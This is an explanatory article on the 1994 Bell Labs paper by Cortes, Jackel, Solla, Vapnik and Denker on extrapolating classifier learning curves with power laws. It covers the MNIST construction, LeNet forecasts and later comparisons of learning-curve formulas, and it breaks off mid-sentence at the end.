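# Cortes, Jackel, Solla, Vapnik and Denker's power-law learning curves (1994)

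## The problem at Bell Labs and what was known about learning curves by 1993

*Learning Curves: Asymptotic Values and Rate of Convergence* describes a way to predict how often a classifier will be wrong after training on a large set of examples, using only its errors after training on smaller sets. The method fits power laws to the measured errors and extends them to larger sets. Corinna Cortes, L. D. Jackel, Sara Solla, Vladimir Vapnik and John Denker, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey, presented the paper at the 1993 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS). It is on pages 327 to 334 of the proceedings, which appeared in 1994, so later authors usually cite it under that year.

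A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as images of handwritten digits into the digits 0 to 9. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, so that its answers match the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible. The number of these examples is the training set size, *l*. Training error is the fraction of them that the trained classifier still gets wrong. Test error is the fraction it gets wrong among examples that were not used in training. Users care about test error because a digit reader in a post office, for example, processes only digits that were not in its training set.

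A learning curve plots expected error against the training set size, *l*. Expected error is the average over all possible training sets of that size, since the draw of examples can shift any single result. People who train neural networks often also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against training time. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), a review of the field, calls that plot a "training curve".

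In a power law, one quantity changes as a fixed power of another. The form that matters here is

test error = *a* + *b*/*l*^α

where *a* is the asymptotic error, the level that the curve approaches as the training set grows without limit. The amplitude *b* sets how far above that level the curve lies at a given *l*, and the exponent α sets how fast the distance shrinks. If α is 1, ten times as much data leaves a tenth of the distance. If α is 1/2, it leaves about a third.

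On a log-log plot, where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten, a pure power law is a straight line with slope −α, so it is easy to check by eye and extend with a ruler. But test error follows a straight line only if *a* is zero. Otherwise the curve flattens as it nears *a*, and only the excess over *a* is straight. Since *a* isn't known in advance, a ruler isn't enough to extend the test error curve.

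### Many candidates and three weeks for one network

The existing digit recogniser at Bell Labs was LeNet, which Le Cun, Boser and colleagues introduced in 1990 in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. LeNet is a convolutional network, which scans the image with small feature detectors that each use the same weights at every position. Because of this sharing, its 98,442 connections use only 2,578 independent weights, a size that suited the training set of fewer than 10,000 digits then available.

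By 1993 the laboratory had 60,000 training digits and many ideas for better classifiers. Designers could vary the number of layers, the number of feature detectors and the pattern of connections, which gave them many possible networks to try. One modified version of LeNet took three weeks to train on the full set, so one machine could train about seventeen such networks a year. In 1995 LeCun, Jackel and colleagues reported training times on a Sparc 10 workstation in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*. These ranged from half a day for a simple linear classifier to 35 days for a committee of three larger networks, with the original LeNet taking three days.

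Cortes and colleagues described a naive strategy for choosing a classifier, which is to train every candidate on a subset of the database small enough to train on quickly, then keep the one that performs best. This works only if the candidates rank in the same order on the subset as on the full database. To show how it can fail, they drew learning curves for three classifiers, and two of the curves cross. Someone who picks the best classifier at 10,000 examples picks the wrong one if the full database holds more than 15,000.

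Suppose two classifiers follow the formula above with α equal to 1. Classifier A has an asymptotic error of 4% and classifier B has one of 2%. At 10,000 examples, A's error is 5% and B's is 6%, so A wins the trial. At 15,000 examples they tie at about 4.7%, and at 60,000 A is at 4.2% and B is at 2.7%. The trial measured only one point on each curve, which isn't enough to tell a high asymptotic error from a large excess that shrinks with more data.

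A classifier with more capacity, which can represent a richer set of decision rules, can usually reach a lower asymptotic error. With few examples, however, it does worse because it can more easily fit their accidental features. A trial on a small set therefore tends to favour the simpler candidate, which is the wrong bias for a laboratory whose database has just grown several times over. According to Viering and Loog, researchers had studied such crossing learning curves since the 1970s, sometimes under the name "scissor effect".

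### Census workers and high school students

The 60,000 digits came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Bell Labs had earlier relied on a postal database with about 7,000 training digits and 2,007 test digits. LeCun and colleagues recall being "starved for training data", and they also distrusted the test results. An error rate of 3% on that test set means about 60 mistakes, so chance alone can move it by several tenths of a percentage point.

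NIST then released a much larger collection and ran a competition on it. Many entrants got below 1% error on digits they had held back from the training set, but did far worse on the official test set. NIST explained that paid census workers had written the training digits, while the test digits came from high school students, whom LeCun and colleagues describe as uncooperative.

Entrants could fairly complain that the training digits came from census workers and the test digits from students, but this mismatch is a more serious problem for anyone extrapolating a learning curve. The extrapolation assumes that training and test error approach the same value, *a*, as the number of training examples, *l*, grows. Here they approach different values. The training error approaches the lowest error the classifier can reach on the census workers' neat digits, and the test error approaches the same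 rule's error on the students' messier ones. The remaining gap reflects the difference between the two groups of writers, and more training data won't close it. The mismatch also worried LeCun and colleagues, who matched a classifier's capacity to the amount and complexity of its training data, a principle known as structural risk minimization, and could not apply it properly across two distributions.

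So Bell Labs mixed the two sources, and Cortes and colleagues describe their database as a half-and-half mixture of the NIST training and test sets. LeCun and colleagues describe the procedure in their 1995 comparison. They used NIST's records to sort the 58,527 test digits by writer, put the digits of 250 writers into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, then filled up each set to 60,000 with digits from the old training data. They named the result MNIST, for "modified NIST". Cortes and colleagues don't use that name, but their database has the same size and proportions.

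Splitting by writer ensured that no student's handwriting appeared in both the new training set and the new test set. The original NIST training set grouped each writer's digits together, so a small subset taken from the front would have contained only a few people's handwriting. The small training sets used for a learning curve have to be representative samples of the large one, or the early points will come from a different and easier task.

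### Why the two errors approach the same value from opposite sides

The theory of learning curves was already well developed by 1993. Viering and Loog trace its beginnings to at least 1965, and many new results appeared in the early 1990s. The starting point is the gap between training and test error, which appears in almost any experiment. For example, Le Cun and colleagues reported that the original LeNet misclassified 1.1% of its training digits and 3.4% of its test digits.

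The reason is fairly simple. Suppose that, of all possible settings of the weights, one is best, and that it has error *a* over the whole population of digits. Training sees only a sample, so it finds whichever setting does best on that sample. On the sample, this setting does at least as well as the overall best one, whose error there averages *a*. Hence training error lies, on average, at or below *a*. On fresh digits no setting can do better than *a*, so test error lies at or above it. As the sample grows, its accidents average out, the trained classifier has less to gain from fitting them, and both errors close in on *a*. (All this assumes that training really finds the best setting for the sample, which nobody could guarantee for a multilayer network.)

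For digits like these, *a* is above zero because the task is unrealizable, meaning that no setting of the weights performs it without error. Le Cun and colleagues attributed about half of LeNet's test errors on the postal digits to faulty segmentation of the images and another quarter to wrong labels. More training examples cannot correct these faults.

How quickly do the two errors close in? Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, gave an exact answer for one important case. Their learner outputs a probability for each label. They scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, and trained it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the training labels most probable. For large *l* the average losses are

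test loss = H₀ + *d*/(2*l*)

training loss = H₀ − *d*/(2*l*)

Here *d* is the number of adjustable parameters and H₀ is the lowest loss any predictor could reach, given the randomness in the labels. A model with 3,000 parameters and 60,000 examples would have a test loss 0.025 above H₀ and a training loss 0.025 below it. Doubling the number of examples would halve both gaps.

The factor 1/*l* comes from the shape of the loss near its minimum. The fitted weights scatter around the best ones by an amount proportional to 1/√*l*, as most statistical estimates do. Near the minimum, the loss rises as the square of the displacement, so a displacement of that size raises the loss by an amount proportional to 1/*l*. The loss on the sample has its minimum at the fitted weights, so it is lower there than at the best weights by an amount of the same size, which explains the symmetry.

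The result assumes that some setting of the weights describes the true source of the labels. If none does, an effective number of parameters replaces *d*. *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*, by Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari, extended the analysis to other smooth losses, including the squared error that most networks of the time were trained to minimise. The 1/*l* terms for test and training loss again differ only in sign.

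### Statistical mechanics and its exponents

Cortes and colleagues drew their theoretical support mainly from physics. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated a network's weights much as physicists treat a large number of interacting particles. Training in their model is noisy and ends at a random setting of the weights, drawn from a distribution that favours low training error. A "temperature" sets how strongly the distribution favours it. They then averaged over the random choice of examples, in the limit of very many weights.

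They found that the learning curve of a smooth network, whose weights vary continuously and whose units respond smoothly, ends in an inverse power law. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, had already obtained an exponent of 1 where the training error is a smooth function of the weights. Some networks without this smoothness jump abruptly from poor to perfect performance once they have enough examples.

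Cortes and colleagues took from this work the idea that training and test error approach a common asymptotic error symmetrically, as power laws, with an exponent between 1/2 and 1. Viering and Loog note that exponents of 1/2 and 1 also appear in the worst-case bounds of statistical learning theory. Those bounds only limit how large the error can be, so the actual curve may fall faster.

This theory fitted a digit recogniser only loosely. Amari and Murata's formula concerns log loss, while Bell Labs counted misread digits, and a count does not vary smoothly with the weights. Counting errors leads to other exponents. According to *Learning Curves for Error Minimum and Maximum Likelihood Algorithms* (1992), a learner that directly minimises its mistakes on a task with a blurred class boundary approaches its lowest error with an exponent of 2/3. In *Four Types of Learning Curves*, Amari and colleagues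 (1992) derived exponents of 1/2, 1 and 2, depending on whether the labels are noisy and whether the learner is random. The exponent of 2 requires noiseless labels and a whole region of perfectly correct weight settings, unlike real handwriting. The other exponents lie inside the range that Cortes and colleagues quoted, but they differ enough that one could not simply look up α for a new network.

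The symmetry fails more easily than the power law. The Gibbs learner picks a decision rule at random, with probability proportional to how plausible the training data make it. In Viering and Loog's summary of Amari and Murata, this learner's test loss is H₀ + *d*/*l*, while its training loss is H₀. The simplest version of the 1993 method assumes that the two losses are equally far from the asymptote, on opposite sides, so it would misjudge the asymptotic error of such a learner. In the physics work, Seung and colleagues found that their two convenient approximations generally fail to give the right shape of the curve for unrealizable rules, the kind Bell Labs faced. Getting the right shape requires the much harder exact calculation.

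All these laws describe large *l*, but they don't specify how large it must be. In 1995 Müller, Finke and colleagues, in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, tested Amari and Murata's formula on small simulated networks. It held only above about 3,000 examples for a network with 108 parameters, and only above about 5,000 for one with 212. At medium sizes the loss fell faster than 1/*l*, so a line fitted there and extended would predict too low a loss for larger training sets. If LeNet's 2,578 weights needed examples in the same proportion, a crude guess, the law would begin to hold between 60,000 and 70,000 digits, which is as many as the Bell Labs database contained or more.

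## The 1993 method and the experiments that tested it

To extend a learning curve beyond its measured points one needs a value for the asymptotic error, *a*, and a few test errors on their own pin it down badly. Cortes and colleagues got the missing information from the training error, which costs almost nothing extra to measure. Since the two errors approach *a* from opposite sides, it lies somewhere between them. Their model for large training sets is

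test error = *a* + *b*/*l*^α

training error = *a* − *c*/*l*^β

where *b* and *c* are the two amplitudes and α and β are positive exponents. They then assumed that the two errors approach *a* symmetrically, with α = β and *b* = *c*, as the calculations from statistical mechanics suggested. Adding and subtracting the two equations now gives

test error + training error = 2*a*

test error − training error = 2*b*/*l*^α

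The power-law terms cancel in the sum, and *a* cancels in the difference. On a log-log plot, the sum is therefore a flat line at height log(2*a*), and the difference is a straight line with slope −α and height log(2*b*) at *l* = 1. Both lines can be extended with a ruler, unlike the test error curve.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on sets of several intermediate sizes, and measure its test and training error at each size.
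2. Plot the logarithms of the sum and of the difference against the logarithm of *l*.
3. Estimate the two straight lines and extract *a*, *b* and α from them.
4. Use these three values to calculate the errors at the full size of the database.

The user can also check the plot for problems before relying on a forecast. If the sum still slopes or the difference still curves, either the training sets are too small or the errors are not symmetric.

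Cortes also presented the method in a dissertation at the University of Rochester, *Prediction of generalization ability in learning machines*. Its theoretical inspiration came from calculations of the expected difference between training and test error in some simple learning machines. Nearly thirty years later, Viering and Loog listed this difference among the quantities that deserve more study, because it might behave more regularly than either error alone.

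### An invented example

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, have each trained on 1,000 and on 4,000 examples, with these made-up results:

| Classifier | *l* | Test error | Training error | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| A | 4,000 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.170 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.160 |
| B | 4,000 | 0.130 | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.080 |

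For A, the sum is 0.200 at both sizes, so *a* is 0.10. The difference halves when *l* quadruples, so α is 0.5. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 64,000 multiplies *l* by sixteen, which divides the difference by four, from 0.050 to 0.0125. The predicted test error is *a* plus half of that difference, or about 0.106. The same steps for B give an *a* of 0.09, an α of 0.5 and a predicted test error of 0.100.

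B has a higher test error than A at both measured sizes, but the two errors meet at about 0.117 at 9,000 examples, and B does better beyond that. Anyone who looked only at the test errors would probably have kept A. B's low training error shows that it fits its small training sets very closely, so more data will remove much of its test error.

The test errors alone also would not have determined A's test error on larger training sets. The values 0.150 and 0.125 fit a curve with α = 1 and *a* ≈ 0.117 just as well, and that curve predicts 0.117 at 64,000 examples instead of 0.106. But under the symmetric model, it would require training errors of about 0.083 and 0.108, and the measured training errors are 0.050 and 0.075.

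In this simple version of the method, the forecast depends much more on *a* than on α. The predicted test error is half the sum plus half the extrapolated difference. The difference can only shrink, so the forecast for A must lie between 0.100 and 0.125 whatever the exponent. If α were 1 instead of 0.5, with the same errors at 4,000 examples, the forecast would move only from 0.106 to 0.102. An error in *a*, however, changes the forecast by the same amount.

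### Unequal amplitudes

The assumption *b* = *c* matters because *a* is calculated from the sum. If the amplitudes differ, the sum is 2*a* + (*b* − *c*)/*l*^α, which varies with *l*. When *b* is larger than *c*, half the sum overstates *a* at every finite training set size.

Cortes and colleagues called the assumption convenient but not crucial. In their experiments the difference still formed a straight line for classifiers with unequal amplitudes, as it should, since it is then (*b* + *c*)/*l*^α. The height of this line gives the total *b* + *c*, though not how the total divides between the two. To find the division they used a weighted sum:

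*c* × test error + *b* × training error = (*b* + *c*)*a*

The power-law terms are now +*bc*/*l*^α and −*bc*/*l*^α, so they cancel again. In practice, one tries different splits of the total until the weighted sum stays constant as *l* changes, then divides that constant by the total to get *a*.

This variant handles cases like the Gibbs learner, where *c* is zero and the training loss alone gives *a*, but it adds a fourth unknown. Two training set sizes give four measured errors, which leaves one to check the symmetric model but none to check this variant. The variant also still needs α = β, because with two exponents the difference is a sum of two power laws, which is generally not a power law itself. It also fails for a network that memorises its training data, because the training error stays at zero even though *a* is not zero.

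### Linear classifiers and a small network

Cortes and colleagues first tested the model on what they call numerous linear classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer. Such a classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. They report good agreement in every case and show one in detail. This classifier had 256 inputs and had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, an unrealizable task. They trained it to minimise the mean squared error. At each training-set size, they used ten different training sets and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the results. Averaging brings the points closer to the expected errors that the theory describes.

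The sum and the difference settled onto straight lines at sizes well below those where the theory's guarantees apply. Cortes and colleagues then fitted the lines using only training sets of up to 2,560 examples and extended the learning curves to about 15,000, roughly six times as many. They call the prediction excellent, and the test was fair because the larger sizes played no part in the fit. Viering and Loog recommend testing fitted learning curves on sizes left out of the fit, because a curve can overfit its points as easily as a classifier can overfit its examples.

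The procedure does not define an "intermediate" size, and the choice can matter for a linear classifier. Viering and Loog describe linear classifiers that minimise squared error, and their test error often peaks when the number of training examples roughly equals the number of inputs, then falls. With 256 inputs, the peak would come at about 256 examples, where Cortes and colleagues' plot begins. They report no such peak, and a penalty on large weights can suppress it. If a peak did occur, points near it could ruin a fit.

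Mukherjee, Tamayo and colleagues (2003) proposed a rule for deciding which training sets are too small to include in the fit. In *Estimating Dataset Size Requirements for Classifying DNA Microarray Data*, they fitted power laws to the errors of classifiers that diagnose cancers from the activity of thousands of genes. At each training set size, they also shuffled the labels and retrained many times. They included a size in the fit only if fewer than 5% of the classifiers trained on shuffled labels had a lower error than the average for classifiers trained on the real labels.

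Cortes and colleagues acknowledged that linear classifiers are too simple for many practical tasks, so they moved on to a fully connected network with 100 inputs, a layer of 10 hidden units and 10 outputs. Each unit received signals from every unit in the layer before, which makes about 1,100 weights. They note that the network operated in its nonlinear regime. If its units had all responded almost in proportion to their input, it would have been little more than a linear classifier. The task was again digit recognition with an asymptotic error above zero, and each point was the mean over 20 training sets.

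The sum and difference again followed straight lines from intermediate sizes on. This experiment tested only the shape of the curves, and Cortes and colleagues give no forecast for this network. A line can also look straight over the measured range before it reaches its final slope. This is worth considering because loss fell faster than 1/*l* at medium sizes in simulations by Müller and colleagues.

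### The forecast for the enlarged LeNet

The laboratory needed a forecast for a modified LeNet with more feature maps, which are the grids of outputs that each feature detector produces as it scans the image. The later LeNet 4 and LeNet 5 were enlarged in the same direction. Training on 12,000 digits made it obvious to Cortes and colleagues that the new network would beat the old one on the full database. They wanted to know by how much, to decide whether to spend three weeks training it.

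They fitted the two lines to three points from the new network and extended its learning curves to 60,000 digits. The predicted test error was less than half that of the old LeNet. They went ahead with the full training and plotted the measured errors beside the predicted ones. They concluded from the good agreement that the method works on real applications.

This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it is one forecast for one network on one database. Cortes and colleagues do not list the three training set sizes, but if the largest was the 12,000 they mention, the extrapolation was about fivefold, which is a mild test of the exponent. Over a fivefold increase in data, the excess over *a* falls to 45% of its starting value if α is 1/2 and to 20% if α is 1. If the test error at 12,000 digits was one percentage point above *a*, all the exponents that the theory allows would give forecasts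 within a quarter of a percentage point of one another.

They also give no number for the prediction error, only the plotted points. They averaged results for the smaller classifiers over ten or twenty training sets, but they describe no repeated runs for LeNet, where each full run took weeks. This makes it hard to tell how much of the agreement was due to chance.

Cortes and colleagues also did not fit any other kind of curve to the same points. With only three training-set sizes, many formulas with three adjustable constants could pass through the test errors exactly, and some of them might have predicted the result at 60,000 equally well. The agreement supports the procedure as a forecasting tool more than it supports the power law as the true form of the curve. They report no failed forecasts, so a reader cannot tell how often the method fails or what a failure looks like on the plot.

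The LeNet case also did not test the problem that motivated the work, which was that two learning curves can cross. The better network was already clear at 12,000 digits, and no forecast in the reported experiments reversed a ranking. The decision was easy because the new network's predicted error was less than half the old network's. Even if the true error had been a third higher than predicted, the new network would still have been clearly better.

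Mukherjee and colleagues printed their forecasts next to the measured errors. They fitted their curves to test errors alone. For telling cancerous from normal colon tissue, the predicted error was 15.2% and the measured error was 16.3%. For predicting whether children with brain tumours would survive treatment, the predicted error was 29.6% and the measured error was 22%. There was already reason to doubt the brain tumour forecast, because the classifier needed about 45 patients to pass the shuffling test and the largest training set in the fit had 40.

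In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) examined how far one can trust a fit to so few points. They trained an 18-layer image network to classify photographs of scenes, and measured the mean and spread of its test error at 50, 100, 200 and 400 images per category. They then drew one random value at each size, fitted a power law with an asymptotic error, and repeated the draw and fit 100 times. Of the formulas they compared, this one extrapolated best to 1,600 images per category, but its estimates of the asymptotic error varied widely.

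So a forecast for a few times as much data can be accurate even when the fitted *a* is wrong. If this carries over to LeNet, a good prediction at 60,000 digits is weak evidence that Cortes and colleagues had the right asymptotic error. Their method does have an advantage over Hoiem and colleagues' fit, because the training errors constrain *a* directly, provided the training and test errors are symmetric or the user has found the right weights.

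### Harder tasks and smaller exponents

Cortes and colleagues also plotted the exponent against the asymptotic error for three tasks, using classifiers with 256 inputs. The exponent fell from roughly 0.9 to roughly 0.6 as the asymptotic error rose, which no theory they knew of could explain. A harder task therefore has both a higher final error and a slower approach to it. Ten times as much data leaves about 13% of the excess error over *a* when the exponent is 0.9, and 25% when it is 0.6.

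"Harder" here means harder for the particular classifier. Cortes and colleagues could change the asymptotic error by adjusting weight decay, a training constraint that keeps the weights small. A tighter constraint lowers the classifier's capacity and so raises its asymptotic error, even though the digits are the same.

They suggested the link might come from the finite number of inputs. The calculations in statistical mechanics assume a very large number of weights, but a linear classifier with 256 inputs has only about 256. They added that results for classifiers with fewer and with more inputs supported this explanation, but they didn't show those results and described the question as still under research.

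If the link held generally, an estimate of *a* would give a rough value for α and leave one fewer unknown to fit. Viering and Loog cite the 1993 paper and the studies by Mukherjee and colleagues and by Hoiem and colleagues as evidence that *a* and α could be related. They also warn that there are few such results and that most are quite preliminary. The three studies don't agree on the direction of the relationship.

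Mukherjee and colleagues' results come nearest to the 1993 pattern. The exponents were 0.28 to 0.70 for their five tasks of recognising a type of tissue and 0.07 to 0.33 for their three harder tasks of predicting the outcome of a treatment, so error again fell more slowly on the harder tasks. But the fitted asymptotic errors were between zero and about 1% for all eight tasks, so they hardly varied with difficulty.

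Some of those asymptotic errors mean very little. The curve for breast cancer outcomes has an exponent of 0.07 and an asymptotic error of 1%, and it would fall to an error of 2% only after about 10²³ patients. The training sets had at most 70 patients, too few to distinguish a very slow approach to a low error from a faster approach to a high one.

Contrary to the 1993 result, Hoiem and colleagues found that large exponents tended to come with high asymptotic errors. They suspect that networks which learn quickly from little data may be too strongly tied to their starting point. The fitting itself is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. When only test errors are fitted, a higher estimate of *a* leaves less error above it, and that excess must shrink proportionally faster to match the data, which requires a larger exponent. In the invented example above, classifier A's two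 test errors fitted both *a* = 0.10 with α = 0.5 and *a* ≈ 0.117 with α = 1.

In one case from their own table, they trained the same 50-layer network on a set of small photographs after two kinds of pretraining (earlier training on other images). After pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the fitted exponent was 0.67 and the asymptotic error was 15.1%. After pretraining on scenes, the exponent was 0.24 and the asymptotic error was −5.6%, which is impossible. When they fixed the exponent at 0.5 and refitted the curves to the three largest training-set sizes, the asymptotic errors became 13.3% and 9.1%, a much smaller gap.

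The link Cortes and colleagues saw is less likely to be an accident of this kind. They estimated *a* from the sum of the errors and α from the difference, so a wrong value for one does not force a wrong value for the other. The trade-off in fitting would also have moved their points in the opposite direction.

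## From 1994 to 2016: the design of LeNet and later tests of power-law fits

Bell Labs went on using learning curves to decide how large its digit recognisers should be. By 1995 several rival methods had overtaken the original LeNet, now renamed LeNet 1. LeCun and colleagues looked for a better network, guided partly by estimates of capacity derived from training and test errors at different training set sizes on MNIST. These estimates showed that the task needed more capacity. They then arrived at the designs of LeNet 4 and LeNet 5 by experimenting with the architecture and studying the recognition errors.

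| Network | Free weights | MNIST test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet 1 | about 2,600 | 1.7% | 3 days |
| LeNet 4 | about 17,000 | 1.1% | 14 days |
| LeNet 5 | about 60,000 | 0.9% | 20 days |

The test errors are uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points, and the times are for a Sparc 10 workstation. LeNet 5 was also trained on extra images, which LeCun and colleagues made by slightly shifting, scaling, rotating and skewing the original digits.

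Cortes and colleagues never named the enlarged network in the 1993 forecast, and LeCun and colleagues don't identify it either. Neither LeNet 4 nor LeNet 5 matches the forecast well. The forecast was for less than half the old LeNet's error, while LeNet 4 has about 65% of LeNet 1's error and LeNet 5 has 53%.

Another network in the 1995 comparison shows the problem with counting weights to measure capacity instead of estimating it from errors. The network was fully connected and had about 123,300 weights, twice as many as there were training digits, yet its test error was only 1.6%. LeCun and colleagues called this "somewhat of a mystery". They conjectured that training passes through a phase in which the weights are small and the network behaves much like a single-layer classifier of low capacity, and that its effective capacity then grows as the weights grow. If they are right, the number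 of weights can greatly overstate what a trained network is able to fit.

LeCun and colleagues also predicted that the advantage of neural networks would become more striking as databases grew, but they were discussing speed and memory, not accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new digit the label of the most similar stored digits, must store and search the whole training set. On MNIST it needed 12 megabytes and about a second per digit, while LeNet 5 needed a quarter of a megabyte and 0.04 seconds. Doubling the database roughly doubles the memory and time that a simple nearest-neighbour search needs but doesn't change what a finished network needs, so the prediction did not depend on extrapolating a learning curve.

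By 1998 the power law had become part of the standard background. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, described LeNet 5 and a commercial system that used it to read bank checks. In their introduction they cite the 1993 paper, among other work, for the formula

test error − training error ≈ *k*(*h*/*l*)^α

where *h* is the effective capacity, *k* is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. This is the difference line of the 1993 method, except that its height now depends on capacity. Raising the capacity lowers the training error but widens the gap, so each training set size has a best capacity, and that best capacity rises as the training set grows.

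The number of free weights is a poor substitute for *h*, as we saw with the fully connected network, but it allows a rough illustration. MNIST had about 8.5 times as many training digits as the postal database for which the laboratory had designed LeNet 1. LeNet 4 has about 6.5 times as many weights as LeNet 1, so *h*/*l* would hardly have changed. LeNet 5 has 23 times as many weights as LeNet 1, which would make its gap larger than LeNet 1's gap on the postal digits.

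In the 1998 experiments, LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet 5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, and concluded from the learning curve that more data would help. With all 60,000 digits, the test error was 0.95% and the training error 0.35%, so the symmetric version of the 1993 method would give an estimate of about 0.65% for the asymptotic error. They then added 540,000 distorted copies of the training digits, and the test error fell to 0.8%. This result is compatible with the estimate but doesn't confirm it, because distorted copies are not fresh digits.

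### Asymptotic error as a measure of data quality

In her dissertation, *Prediction of generalization ability in learning machines*, Cortes presented the forecasting method, worked out new measures of capacity from her experiments, and introduced the soft margin classifier. The earlier optimal margin classifier could be trained only if some setting separated the training examples without error. The soft margin version tolerates some errors, so a few mislabelled or unusual examples do less damage. On MNIST it equalled LeNet 4's test error of 1.1%, although it had no built-in knowledge about images.

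The asymptotic error *a* depends partly on the classifier's limitations and partly on faults in the data. If the classifier has enough capacity to represent any decision rule, only the error caused by the data remains. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang used this idea in *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality* to estimate the lowest error any classifier could reach on a given kind of data.

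Their data came from a log of transmission errors on AT&T's long-distance network. A classifier had to predict from 21 days of a connection's history whether serious trouble would occur in the following week. A third of the 16,325 examples ended in trouble, so a classifier that always predicted "no trouble" would have an error of 33%. They trained neural networks with 3 to 40 hidden units on 14,512 of the examples. A network with five hidden units had the lowest test error, 29%, and larger networks overfitted.

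Cortes, Jackel and Chiang took the mean of each network's training and test errors as an estimate of *a*. The estimate levelled off at about 24% for networks with around 30 hidden units. They repeated the experiment with learning vector quantization, which assigns each input to the nearest of a set of adjustable prototypes, and got 25%. They conjectured that no classifier, however complex, could do better than about 25% on this task with any number of such examples.

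The agreement between two quite different classifiers gives this figure some support, but both estimates assume symmetric errors, which can't be checked with an experiment at one training set size. Averaging is also least reliable for large networks, which matter most here, because once a network memorises its training set, its training error is zero and the mean is half the test error. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang avoided this case by requiring enough examples to keep the training error above zero, but this doesn't make the errors symmetric.

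Cortes and Jackel (1997) patented the procedure in *Method and Apparatus for Determining the Limit on Learning Machine Accuracy*, having applied in October 1994. A computer trains a classifier, averages its training and test errors, doubles its capacity and repeats. It stops when the average changes by less than a chosen amount, preferably 5 to 10%. A temporary plateau would stop the process too early. Cortes and Jackel acknowledged that plateaus can occur but ignored them as rare.

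### Power laws against exponentials and logarithms

All this work came from one laboratory. Other researchers tried various formulas on other classifiers and data, and Viering and Loog reviewed their results. Several of these studies used decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests. Frey and Fisher found that a power law fitted best on 12 of 14 datasets, even though their version had no asymptotic error and so had to fall towards zero. Gu and colleagues used larger datasets, allowed for an asymptotic error and added logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. They found that their power law extrapolated best overall. Kolachina and colleagues also preferred a power law after comparing several formulas for machine translation in 30 settings. They measured translation quality with a score that rises as the system improves, so this kind of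 curve can also describe measures other than error.

Other formulas sometimes fitted better than a power law. In a study of decision trees on 121 datasets, at least one of the formulas fitted 86 of the learning curves well. An exponential fitted best in 64 cases and a power law with an asymptotic error in only 13. Another study tried several kinds of classifier on four datasets and favoured a logarithm, but it did not test the power law with an asymptotic error, and a falling logarithm must eventually predict an error below zero. Researchers who trained neural networks on four artificial tasks found exponential curves for the two with binary inputs and power laws for the two with real-valued inputs, though the better fit was not always clear.

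The study of 121 datasets, which looks like the strongest evidence against the power law, measured only how well each formula fitted observed points. The 1993 method has to predict points that nobody has observed yet. Suppose a classifier's error is 4 percentage points above *a* at 1,000 examples and 2 points above it at 2,000. An exponential halves this excess every 1,000 additional examples, while a power law with an exponent of 1 halves it every time the number of examples doubles. At 1,500 examples the exponential gives an excess of 2.8 points and the power law gives 2.7, a difference that random variation could easily hide. At 10,000 examples the exponential predicts an excess of less than 0.01 points, and the power law predicts 0.4. Gu and colleagues tested extrapolation, so their result is more relevant to Bell Labs' problem.

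An exponential may also fit best on small datasets simply because the curve has not yet reached its final shape, as in the simulations by Müller and colleagues. A formula that falls steeply and then flattens could fit the early points well and still predict poorly at larger sizes.

For some tasks, though, the exponential is exactly right. Viering and Loog give an example from Cover and Hart, in which a nearest-neighbour classifier has to separate two equally common classes that lie far apart. It makes a mistake only if every training example comes from the wrong class, and the chance of that halves with each new example. More recently, Bousquet and colleagues proved that for a task that can be performed without error, the best possible learner has a learning curve that is exponential, power-law or arbitrarily slow. Their result doesn't cover unrealizable tasks such as Bell Labs' digits.

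Even where a power law does hold, it need not be the kind that Cortes and colleagues expected. Peterson analysed a nearest-neighbour classifier whose single input is a random number between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the label is "yes". The expected test error is

1/3 + (3*l* + 5)/(2(*l* + 1)(*l* + 2)(*l* + 3))

For large *l* the second term is close to 1.5/*l*², so the exponent is 2, well outside the range from 1/2 to 1. The training error is always zero, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour. The symmetric version of the 1993 method would therefore estimate *a* as about 1/6, half the true value.

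### How often learning curves cross

Later comparisons support Cortes and colleagues' warning about crossing learning curves. According to Viering and Loog, Perlich and colleagues compared logistic regression with decision trees on 36 datasets, and the curves crossed on 15. Logistic regression, the simpler method, did better with few examples, and the trees did better with many. Ng and Jordan compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a probabilistic classifier that treats the inputs as independent within each class, and the curves crossed on 7 of 15 datasets.

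These counts do not directly measure the risk of a wrong choice. A crossing misleads the designer only if it lies between the size of the trial and the size of the full database. Both studies compared different types of classifier, whereas the designers of LeNet often compared versions of one network, whose curves may cross more or less often. A count can also be too low, because two curves may cross beyond the last measured point. Perlich and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier claim that learning curves do not cross, noting that the datasets behind it may have been too small.

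### Larger collections of learning curves

Researchers have since built databases of learning curves that cover hundreds of tasks. *LCDB 1.0* (Mohr, Viering and colleagues, 2023) includes curves for 20 classification methods. Viering and Loog's summary of that work reports that power laws often fitted well, but not necessarily better than other formulas. On the larger datasets, four formulas with four adjustable constants often did about equally well. When the fit used enough of the curve, two of them did better than the four-constant power law and exponential.

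One of these two can be written as
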